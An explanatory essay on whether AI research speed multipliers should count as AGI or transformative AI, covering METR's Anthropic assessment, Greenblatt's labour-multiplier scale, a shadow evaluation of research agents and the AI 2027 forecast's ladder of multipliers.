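# Whether AI R&amp;D speed multipliers should count as AGI or transformative AI

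## What a research speed multiplier measures, and what AGI and transformative AI mean

An AI R&D speed multiplier is how many times faster AI research and development goes with help from AI than without it. At a multiplier of two, a laboratory does in one year what would otherwise take two. AI companies, outside evaluators and forecasters increasingly describe progress in these terms. Some of them treat a large enough multiplier as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI, others as a sign that one of these is close, and others as neither. AGI means roughly AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

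One company may already be making two years of progress in one. In November 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after about eleven weeks of work with internal data and staff interviews. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the reason and guessed that much of the speed-up came from AI itself, but warned that the doubling might hold only for well-specified tasks, the kind a program can grade. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research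 but said it was hard to tell by how much. He promised a separate report on where Anthropic now stands under its own safety policy. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A laboratory can therefore apparently double its pace while still relying on people for the most important work.

METR's figure compares Anthropic now with Anthropic a year earlier, when the staff already had AI help. It therefore isn't strictly a multiplier in the sense above, which compares research with AI to research without it.

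### Four numbers from one laboratory

People use "Nx" to mean at least four different things. The first is how much faster a worker finishes a task with an AI model than alone, such as a programmer writing a piece of code. The second, the labour multiplier, is the speed-up a laboratory would get if its research staff worked N times faster and its computing power stayed the same. The third, the progress multiplier, is how many times faster algorithms or capabilities actually improve after accounting for bottlenecks, the parts of a process that don't speed up and so limit the whole. The fourth is the number of months between one model generation and the next.

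In a hypothetical laboratory, researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half choosing experiments, reading results and talking to each other. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and doesn't change the rest, a week's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 of a week, so the labour multiplier is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives almost the same example, in which coding is half of an engineer's job and a tenfold gain in coding only roughly doubles the engineer's output.

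The researchers also need chips for their experiments, and the laboratory has no more chips than before. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so that the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × computing power). Algorithms then improve √1.8 ≈ 1.35 times faster. The laboratory still trains a new flagship model every January, when a new data centre opens, but each model improves more on the previous one than it otherwise would have.

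| Quantity | Speed-up in the invented laboratory |
|---|---|
| A programmer's speed on coding tasks | 10x |
| Research labour | about 1.8x |
| Progress in algorithms | about 1.35x |
| Frequency of new model generations | 1x |

If the managers decided to ship a smaller update every quarter, new models would come out four times as often with no change in the research. Even a claim about "progress" needs to specify what kind of progress it means. If half of the yearly gain in capabilities comes from better algorithms and half from growing computing power, this laboratory's capabilities improve only about 1.17 times faster.

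The square root and the even splits are assumptions, but under them a laboratory could double its progress with its human researchers still busy, while a tenfold speedup would leave little room for them. Instantaneous coding would raise this laboratory's labour multiplier only to 2 and its progress multiplier only to about 1.4. Doubling its progress requires four times the labour, so AI has to take over at least three quarters of the researchers' work. Making ten years of progress in one requires a hundred times the labour, so people can keep at most 1% of their old work. These requirements loosen if researchers can substitute tasks that AI does easily for tasks it can't do.

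Multiplying the labour that goes into AI research by N is different from multiplying AI progress by N, since labour is only one input, as a commenter noted while drafting an entry for the glossary of AI milestones at AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles. Real figures are often narrower still, because they cover coding rather than research as a whole. For example, the coding speed-up that Anthropic staff reported in surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, according to 80,000 Hours, while forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the gain for coders at AI companies at about 2x.

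### AGI as an ability, transformative AI as an effect

Most definitions of AGI describe what a system can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper usually known as "Levels of AGI", instead grades systems by performance (how well they do tasks) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do). A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, an Exceptional system reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everybody. To count as general, a system has to perform at the given level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but it doesn't have to do physical work.

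METR's *AGI* briefly surveys the definitions in use and offers its own working definition, which is AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including months-long projects. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky quotes a broader wording from surveys of experts, in which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such machines would be able to automate nearly all economic activity.

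These are far apart. Morris and colleagues think that many of the older definitions best fit their Competent level, while OpenAI's fits Exceptional. Two people can therefore agree about what a system does but disagree about whether it is AGI, because one has the median professional in mind and the other the top 1%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, classes the DeepMind scheme as a structured space with no single threshold. "A tenfold multiplier is AGI" has no definite meaning in that scheme until the speaker picks a level. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

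The DeepMind scheme also has a column for narrow systems, which includes AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, at the Superhuman level. An AI that was brilliant at machine-learning engineering but mediocre at everything else would belong in the same column, however much it sped up its developer's research.

Transformative AI is a different sort of concept. Karnofsky coined the working definition for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he co-founded (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as AI that sets off a transition at least as big as the one that farming or industrialisation brought about. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, he adds a more detailed version, which any one of three things would satisfy:

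- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that later gets the main credit for such a transition.
- AI that could do the tasks making up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or over half of total world wages (both as of 2016), unaided and at a cost similar to that of employing people.
- Some technology that is itself AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becoming the main driver of such a transition.

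He meant the term to be broader than AGI. A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did and still lack many human abilities.

Comparing transformative AI to the industrial revolution sets a very high bar. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, complains that people hear "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Others use the term less strictly. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report by the European think tank CFG, found definitions ranging upward from the reorganisation of single industries,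 and adopted a middle one, "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power".

A growth rate gives a more precise test. METR lists a definition from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, which is world GDP growth of 10% a year. The world economy would double in about seven years at that rate, compared with about twenty-three years at 3%, which is nearer the present rate. Economists can at least model what would satisfy such a definition.

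Nadella offered his 10% as a mark of AGI, though, and METR lists it beside another effect-based definition of AGI, $100 billion in profits. Conversely, two of Karnofsky's three conditions for transformative AI depend on what AI is capable of rather than on its effects. Morris and colleagues argue that definitions of AGI should consider only a system's potential, not its deployment. They see a problem in OpenAI's appeal to economic value because law, ethics or social resistance might prevent a system from ever doing the valuable work it is able to do.

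A research speed multiplier measures AI's effect on the pace of work within the AI industry. Concluding from it that a system is AGI requires inferring the system's abilities from that effect, while concluding that the system is transformative AI requires extrapolating from AI laboratories to everything else. Either inference can fail without the other.

### Machines that design machines

The idea that connects research speed multipliers with AGI and transformative AI comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in an argument usually dated to 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better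 ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion", and people would never need to invent anything else.

Good starts from general ability and derives skill at machine design as a special case. Concluding from a high research multiplier that AGI has arrived reverses this inference, and Good's argument doesn't support the reversal. His feedback loop still applies, though, and it doesn't obviously require generality. AISafety.info defines "seed AI" as AI with enough programming ability to start a process of self-improvement that leads to superintelligence, and notes that it might not qualify as AGI when it starts. OpenAI has adopted a milder form of Good's idea. Its *Built for broad benefit* predicts that AI doing AI research will become the determining factor in the pace of progress within the next few years.

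Karnofsky supplied the link to transformation in 2021. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, describes what he calls PASTA, a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement: one AI system, or a collection of them, that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He thinks this could be narrower than AGI and still be plenty. His mechanism is a loop in which more ideas lead to more AI systems, which lead to more ideas. The loop doesn't run today because innovation still needs people at some point, and the number of people grows slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves, so that limit would go away. (The definition leaves open how large the speed-up has to be, which matters when the claim is about explosive growth.)

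Karnofsky identifies the word "all" as the weakest point of his argument. If AI could automate 99% of what science needs, the remaining 1% might hold everything back. AI systems might propose experiments that they can't run, or run experiments and then wait for regulatory clearance. He concedes that his conclusions need extreme automation and that he hasn't shown how to get it, but he replies that this automation needn't cover the whole economy. Better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes might be enough, because together they could produce explosive growth in energy, materials and computing power. This seems right, but most of that list is heavy physical equipment.

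AI research is one of the fields of science and technology that PASTA covers. It is unusual because most of its experiments run on computers and don't have to wait for a patient to recover or a factory to open. A laboratory that fully automates AI research, with AI systems doing all the research and engineering, has automated the part of PASTA that is probably easiest to automate. It will automate the rest only if its faster progress produces AI systems that can do the other sciences too.

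### Three readings and four assumptions

Someone who says that a tenfold multiplier "is" AGI could mean one of three things. On the identity reading, reaching the multiplier is all there is to being AGI or transformative AI. On the sufficiency reading, only a system that is already AGI or transformative AI could produce such a multiplier, so reaching it proves that such a system exists. On the predictor reading, the multiplier is a sign that AGI or transformative AI will follow soon.

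The identity reading is the easiest to dismiss, since none of the definitions above mentions the speed of AI research. One could stipulate it to have something to measure, but the term would then be less useful for what people want it for, such as predicting what happens to jobs or the balance of power. The other two readings make claims about the world. A single laboratory that reached the multiplier with AI that plainly isn't general would refute the sufficiency reading, though whether a multiplier is sufficient may well depend on whether it is twofold or tenfold. The predictor reading can be true even if the sufficiency reading is false, but it needs to give a date or at least a range of dates. 80,000 Hours takes a practical position that drops the label, arguing that what matters is whether AI systems could have transformative effects, "whether we call these AGI or not".

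Anyone who treats a large multiplier as equivalent to AGI or transformative AI relies on some or all of four assumptions.

One claim is that the speed-up requires general ability. Small speed-ups clearly don't. Compilers make programmers enormously faster than writing machine code by hand, and Morris and colleagues list them at level 0, "No AI". METR likewise allows that systems short of AGI might substantially automate AI research. 80,000 Hours points out that AI research has a lot in common with the coding and mathematics that current models do best, so it could speed up well before other fields. But the work left over after the coding is choosing what to try, judging ambiguous results and keeping a long project on course, which looks a lot like general ability. The claim therefore depends on whether a laboratory can make ten years of progress in one year without automating that remaining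 work, which the invented laboratory couldn't do.

Another assumption is that faster labour means faster progress. The table shows the gap between the two as 1.8 versus 1.35, but its real size depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which nobody has measured well enough to settle the question.

The speed-up also has to last. Suppose AGI is ten years away at the old pace. A permanent doubling brings it in five years, but a doubling that fades after one year brings it in nine. Since the multiplier compares research with AI to research without it, a high value doesn't guarantee that progress is accelerating. 80,000 Hours expects the growth of computing power and of the research workforce to run into bottlenecks around 2030. If those bottlenecks halved the pace of research without AI, a multiplier of two would only keep progress at its old pace. The strong version of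 the assumption is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or computing power.

The assumption that capability leads to change in the world matters only for transformative AI, at least if AGI is defined by potential. For example, a company could train an Expert-level general system and use it only in-house for AI research. The company would have AGI by DeepMind's scheme, even though world GDP would grow that year at about the same rate as it would have without the system.

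## Capability levels defined by research speed: Greenblatt's scale

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes AI progress by the labour multiplier that AI systems give an AI company, and mostly avoids the word AGI. A "3x AI" helps a company as much as tripling the speed of its staff would, and the scale continues to "10x AIs" and beyond.

Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, posted by the end of 2024, sets several conditions in its definition. The baseline is staff with only the AI systems publicly available in January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT came out. The company may spend as much on running its AI assistants as on salaries. Without this limit, it could reach a high level just by using extreme amounts of computing power on every task. The company also gets some time, perhaps six months,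 to learn to work with the assistants. Speed-ups in hardware research don't count.

He then guesses what AIs at each level would be like:

| Level | How capable the AI generally feels | Tasks it can do, in human working time | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | An engineer in the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires | 4 hours | about 1.6x |
| 10x AI | A median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic | 2 days | about 3.2x |
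| TEDAI | A top human expert in virtually every field | over a year | very unclear, perhaps 15x |

The 3x and 10x AIs would also know far more than such an engineer and work much faster, but they would be less robust, and the 3x AI would sometimes do really stupid things. He put question marks on the task lengths, which come from a framework by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. According to AISafety.info, a "1-month AGI" can do things like develop new apps or review scientific papers.

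TEDAI stands for "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI". It beats the best human experts at virtually every task that a person could do remotely, works at least twice as fast and costs at most five times as much. Greenblatt originally required it to cost half as much, but dropped this because wages would fall and computing prices would rise until employers hardly cared whether they paid for people or AI. Only TEDAI's definition requires generality. A 3x or 10x AI, the other two levels, could in principle have any mix of abilities that produces the speed-up.

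Greenblatt's guesses about the abilities AI would have at each multiplier may have been too low. A commenter under his post expected a 3x AI to be smarter than the table suggests, since OpenAI's o3 model plausibly already felt as smart as a 60th-percentile junior hire at Google. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports a later estimate that supports the commenter: Greenblatt put the labour multiplier at Anthropic at only about 1.6x in 2026, when its staff reported 4x. If he is right, AI had the abilities he associated with 3x well before the multiplier reached that level.

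### Why measure labour?

Greenblatt uses this scale mainly because he worries about AI that can greatly accelerate research and development in general. AI research matters most because speeding it up could quickly lead to much more capable systems. "AGI" is less useful for this purpose. Some people define it to coincide with TEDAI, but Greenblatt expects 3x AIs to arrive more than a year before AIs that are superhuman across the board. He wants to discuss which safety measures would work at each stage in between.

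Greenblatt considers several alternatives. He thinks describing an AI as "about as smart as a median engineer" is sometimes worthwhile, but people disagree radically about which systems fit such descriptions. He isn't confident that task length is the key variable, and he doesn't see how to measure it even in principle. A multiplier on overall AI progress would depend on how many chips a company has and how much of its progress comes from hardware. The same model could therefore have different progress multipliers at two companies, while its labour multiplier would vary less.

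This last reason also means that the labour multiplier can't predict by itself when AGI will arrive. It is a better measure of an AI's abilities because it leaves out many of the things that determine how fast AI will actually improve, and a forecast has to account for those things.

The editor who drafted AISafety.info's glossary entry on labour multipliers liked Greenblatt's sketches of each level but found the definition niche and "struggled to articulate why readers should care about it". Another commenter replied that it helps people forecast AI progress concretely, at a level of detail that is neither too fine nor too coarse. That is a good reason for forecasters to care, but it is less helpful to somebody who wants to know what a 10x AI would do to their job.

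The definition is also unclear about how to count the data that AIs generate or grade, which companies use in training reasoning models. A commenter under the post asked whether a company could have built such models without this data if its employees had worked twice as fast. If not, a model as modest as GPT-4.1 might already have counted as more than a 2x AI, which nobody intended. Greenblatt replied that he only means work that employees would otherwise do or typically do. The commenter pointed out that the definition could then underrate an AI. One that was mediocre at the staff's usual work might be so good at mass-producing training environments that it set off an intelligence explosion, yet still score below 2x. Greenblatt suggested counting an AI as 2x if it either doubles ordinary labour or makes overall AI progress more than 1.5 times faster. That seems sensible, but it brings back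 the measure of overall progress he was trying to avoid.

### From labour to overall progress

For a 3x AI, Greenblatt calculates the speed-up in overall AI progress as

2/5 × (2 × (1 − tax) + 1) + 3/5

The 2/5 is the share of AI progress that comes from software, meaning better algorithms. The 3/5 is the share from everything else, mainly more hardware, and this progress continues at its old pace. The expression in the outer brackets is the new speed of software progress. Its 1 is the old speed, and its 2 is the extra speed that tripling the labour would add if computing power weren't a limit (3 − 1 = 2). The tax is the fraction of this extra speed that the company loses because its researchers don't have enough computing power for their experiments.

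With no tax, software goes three times as fast, and overall progress is 2/5 × 3 + 3/5 = 1.8 times as fast. A 25% tax, which is Greenblatt's best guess, cuts the extra speed from 2 to 1.5 and gives 1.6x. A 50% tax gives 1.4x. For any labour multiplier N, the formula simplifies to 1 + 2/5 × (N − 1) × (1 − tax), which produces these results:

| Labour multiplier | No tax | 25% tax | 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
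| 3x | 1.8x | 1.6x | 1.4x |
| 10x | 4.6x | 3.7x | 2.8x |

His own estimate for a 10x AI is 3.2x, which implies a tax of about 39%. He expects the tax to rise with the multiplier, because computing power becomes a tighter constraint as labour speeds up. Software and hardware each add to progress, so fast software progress keeps adding to the total even if hardware improves no faster than before. The hardware share therefore doesn't cap the total, unlike in Amdahl's law, where the steps you can't speed up limit how much faster the whole job can go.

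Greenblatt also suggests a rougher rule, taking the square root of the labour multiplier as a starting guess for the effect of limited computing power. Taken literally, it gives much lower speedups than his other numbers. Tripling labour would make software progress √3 ≈ 1.7 times faster and overall progress only 1.3 times faster, while a 10x AI would make overall progress 1.9 times faster. The equivalent taxes are 63% and 76%. If the square root instead gives overall progress directly, the results are 1.7x and 3.2x, close to his own estimates, but then the split between software and hardware doesn't affect the result. A 10x AI might therefore speed up overall progress by about 1.9x to 4.6x, depending on the tax.

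The 2/5 share for algorithms is uncertain too. In 2026, in *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt put the share of progress that comes from algorithms at perhaps 60% or 80%. With those shares and a 25% tax, a 3x AI would speed up overall progress by 1.9x or 2.2x rather than 1.6x. He nevertheless estimated that AI was making engineers about 1.6 times faster but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, partly because engineering is only some of the labour that research needs.

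With the original 2/5, doubling overall progress would take 3.5x the labour with no tax, 4.3x with a 25% tax and 6x with a 50% tax. All three figures fall between the 3x and 10x levels, where the AI Greenblatt imagines is between a weak junior engineer and a median engineer at a top company. If his sketches are roughly right, a company could double its overall progress with an AI that few people would call AGI.

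### Would a tenfold multiplier mean that AGI is close?

The software engineer Steve Newman, in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs that appear in the future. In his slow scenario, AI companies use AI wherever they can but speed up their researchers only twofold, because AI doesn't produce the conceptual breakthroughs that further progress needs. AI in this scenario is as embedded in daily life by 2035 as the smartphone, but still hasn't had any earth-shaking impact. On this view, a twofold multiplier could last for years without leading to AGI.

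Greenblatt asked Newman in the comments about a much larger multiplier. In his scenario, AI has automated the vast majority of a research engineer's job by January 2027, and this helps an AI company as much as making its researchers ten times faster. He asked whether this would substantially change Newman's view of whether AGI would arrive by 2030, and guessed that it wouldn't. Greenblatt thought the scenario was about 20% likely, or 25% allowing for time to adopt the AI. He later wrote in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that he expected a speed-up in research engineering of only around 2x by early 2027.

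Newman said it would, because a tenfold productivity boost would require "something pretty close to AGI". If it happened by January 2027, he would conclude that AI was already close to AGI. If the AI responsible turned out to be still far from AGI, he would be very confused, but would probably still expect AGI sooner, since the boost would suggest that almost all work is easy for AI.

Both men would therefore treat a 10x AI as evidence that AGI was coming, but for different reasons. Newman's reason is close to the sufficiency reading. Greenblatt thought scaling up existing methods could plausibly produce a 10x AI, but that fully automating AI research would probably require qualitatively new components. He also thought a company with a 10x AI might find those components quickly, which is a version of the predictor reading. If computing power were the main constraint, Greenblatt's reason would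 be much weaker, but Newman's would be unaffected.

The first of Newman's two arguments was that AI would have to take over at least 90% of what researchers do, including tasks that need taste and tacit knowledge. He suspected that a surprisingly large fraction of work is "AGI complete", meaning that only something close to full AGI could do it as well as people. He admitted that this was an intuition and that he had never worked in an AI laboratory.

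The second argument was about delegation. Greenblatt compared the AIs to nearly free junior hires who work around the clock at ten times human speed. Newman replied that managing junior developers sometimes took him longer than doing the work himself, and that no team he had led as sole technical lead was more than about five times as productive as he was alone. A senior researcher who spends all day assigning tasks and checking results might also lose the hands-on experience that good judgment depends on.

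Greenblatt replied that speed and quantity would make the extra management worthwhile. A company with vast amounts of cheap labour can reject most of the work, and it can train an AI on a project once and then copy it many times. He also conceded that "junior" was the wrong word, because he meant AIs at least as good as the median engineer an AI company hires. AIs that capable make his scenario more plausible, but they are also closer to what Newman was describing.

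### An AI that is useless at half the job

One of Greenblatt's replies was a counterexample to the 90% claim. Suppose researchers split their time equally between two equally good lines of research, and progress on one can substitute for progress on the other. AI speeds up the first line 30x and doesn't help with the second. The company could still speed up by more than 10x, because its researchers would all move to the first line.

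The size of the gain depends on how quickly good ideas on the first line run out. With no diminishing returns, moving everyone there would make the company 30 times faster. If progress on each line instead grows with the square root of effort, total progress rises from √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41 to √30 ≈ 5.48, so research goes only 3.9 times faster. Staff who ran N times faster and still split their time would produce 1.41 × √N, which equals 5.48 when N is 15. The AI therefore counts as a 15x AI on Greenblatt's scale, even though it can't do half of what the researchers used to do.

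This works only because either line can replace the other. In the hypothetical laboratory described earlier, every project needs both code and well-chosen experiments, so moving staff to coding wouldn't help. Whether a 10x AI has to be general therefore depends on whether research can do without the skills it lacks.

Another participant in the thread argued that progress comes mainly from picking the right trick and making it work in a very large model, which takes research taste and an understanding of the whole system. The commenter thought faster engineering might double the productivity of research labour but wouldn't multiply it by ten. They also argued that an AI that could reliably pick out the best ideas would be AGI, at which point human cognitive labour would no longer be needed. Greenblatt instead had the impression, as did most people with relevant experience he had talked to,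 that engineering makes up most of the labour and that plenty of researchers have good enough taste.

The counterexample shows that a large labour multiplier doesn't logically require a general AI. But Greenblatt thought that this kind of specialisation might make only a twofold difference, and that the AIs behind a tenfold speed-up would in practice be "quite general and capable" and in some sense close to AGI.

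It is harder to argue that narrow AI is enough for full automation of AI research than for a 10x speedup. With a 10x AI, people can still do whatever the AI does badly. Without them, the AI needs expert-level ability at every essential part of research, from choosing questions to noticing that a result is wrong. It still might not need every human ability. Greenblatt later wished he had included full automation as a separate level, probably below TEDAI, because TEDAI also requires fixing weaknesses that may not matter for AI research, such as poor vision.

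### Giving agents a whole research question

Whether AI can do the less routine parts of research is partly an empirical question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including Newman, tested it in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the central question of a good paper that wasn't yet public, then asked the paper's original authors to review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problem.

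The two questions came from submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken down into separate traits, and whether these can be measured and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other, from a group at the University of Toronto, concerned models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when changes in new data make such a model less accurate, but not when they are harmless.

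Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had full access to the web, graphics processors for experiments and $3,000 to spend on running the model. It could also get other AI systems to review its drafts. The human organisers fixed a software bug, extended the deadline from five days to six and asked for a more readable rewrite, but didn't help with the research.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed broken computing environments by themselves, although nine of the eleven coauthors who answered the question beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. One agent found that training a model to adopt only the style of a misaligned AI didn't make it misbehave more broadly. Its reviewer considered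 this significant and had expected otherwise based on earlier work.

The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It studied five apparently hand-picked traits and measured each mainly by counting words from a list. Its reviewer, David Africa, pointed out that this could be circular, since the agent had trained the model on text full of such words. The agent working on the detector ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and then argued that looking inside the model couldn't help, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

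The AI subagent that reviewed the agents' drafts never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later identified. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

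To check that the software around the model wasn't to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for running coding agents. This agent found a real dataset to test on, whereas the earlier one had relied mostly on artificial changes. But it used its whole budget in just over two days and again produced nothing new.

These results call for caution because there were only two questions, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't just report failure, which may have pushed them towards negative results. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and they disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Even with these limitations, the rejections don't look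 like close calls. The coauthors hadn't considered failure certain in advance, as their median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%.

The experiment is good evidence that these agents couldn't fully automate this kind of research in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about labour multipliers, because the agents worked alone. A researcher with the same agent could have looked at the failed experiments after 14 hours, suggested a better dataset and let it carry on. If Greenblatt is right that engineering is most of the labour, an AI that fails a shadow evaluation could still be a 3x AI. Reaching 10x this way would be much harder, since people could spend only a tenth of their former time on everything the agents did badly. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research rather than improving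 a score that a program can compute.

A company that reached 10x might still be a long way from transforming the economy. In a separate discussion of AI timelines, one commenter guessed that AIs able to do tasks that take experts a few days could make software engineering ten times faster, and perhaps machine-learning research too if computing power didn't hold it back. The commenter called this arguably "just mildly transformative", but thought it would be a huge deal if it happened in many fields at once. Greenblatt expects his multipliers to carry over to other research only if people can do it entirely in software, can measure the results as easily as in AI research, and have optimised AI for it just as heavily. Most laboratory science can't be done entirely in software.

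## AI 2027 and its ladder of multipliers

Greenblatt starts from a multiplier and guesses what AI with that multiplier would be like. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, instead describes what AI can do at each stage and then estimates how much faster research would go as a result. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which automates its own research and, in one of two endings, has superintelligence by December 2027. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland, both of the AI Futures Project. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, although their median forecasts were somewhat later.

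### What the multiplier counts

The "AI R&D progress multiplier" in AI 2027 measures how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. At 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, which AI 2027 estimates accounts for about half of AI progress. When the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, OpenBrain's computing power is still growing at the normal rate, so overall AI progress is only about five times faster. Greenblatt expected his "10x AI", which multiplies labour rather than algorithmic progress, to speed up overall progress by a factor of only 3.2.

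*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines the multiplier by comparing two versions of the same project, one that uses AI freely and one that can use it only in static roles, such as generating training data or serving as the subject of an experiment. Neither can add much computing power, and both have the human staff that OpenBrain would have had if its past growth had continued. Without this last condition, a company could raise its multiplier by sacking people, because a smaller staff would make slower progress without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this rule "the least bad solution we've found".

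A multiplier also doesn't measure how long progress can continue. In the scenario's example, human researchers halve the cost of training a model like GPT-4 every year, and would reach hard limits after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, the cost halves every 3.65 days, but research reaches the same limits after 18 to 37 days.

### From an ability to a number

The ladder has four rungs. The multipliers and human-only times below are Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates, and the times assume no added computing power.

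| Rung | What the AI can do | Multiplier on algorithmic progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next rung | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research | 5x | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher's whole job | 25x | 19 years | August 2027 |
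| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250x | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000x | | December 2027 |

The first two rungs also set requirements for computing power and speed. The company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers on 5% of its computing power, and each agent must finish its tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best person.

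Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster. Research as a whole would speed up much less, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to decide what to try next. To estimate the multiplier, they list ways a company could use nearly unlimited coding labour. Concentrating computing power on the most important project might speed up research 1.5 to 3 times. Running smaller experiments might add a factor of 1.2 to 2, and so might catching bugs before they waste computing power. More elaborate experiments raise the estimate slightly, while having thousands of copies with the same blind spots lowers it slightly. The combined estimate is 5.8x, with a 90% interval from 3.4x to 10x, and from this they forecast 5x. The scenario itself uses 4x.

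AI 2027 settles on a multiplier of 25x for the superhuman AI researcher. It tried three methods, which gave 417x, 26x and 24x, and treats the first as suspect because the result felt too high.

The method that gave 26x starts by imagining that OpenBrain's staff all work 30 times faster. Its chips don't speed up, so each researcher has a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour's worth of work. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their usual pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. That gives 30 × 0.22, or about 7x. (Their formula actually gives 26%, or nearly 8x, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.) They then multiply by 3 for having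 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best one, and reduce the result because the workers are copies of each other.

The higher rungs depend on "research taste", which means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer for taste alone was 3.25 times. By definition, a superintelligent AI researcher is above the best human by twice the gap between the best and median researchers, so its multiplier is 3.25² ≈ 10 times higher, or 250x. Another factor of eight, which they call a rough estimate, gives 2,000x for superintelligence. The top half of the ladder therefore extrapolates eight people's guesses about human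 colleagues to machines far better than any human. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge this, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

The multipliers turn the human-only times into dates. At a constant 25x, the 19 years from the second rung to the third would take about nine months. Since the multiplier rises towards 250x along the way, the median in the supplement's simulation is only about four months. Davidson and Houlden, who also take such feedback seriously, model the same process differently in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* and give roughly a 20% chance to anything faster than that median.

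### From the number back to an ability

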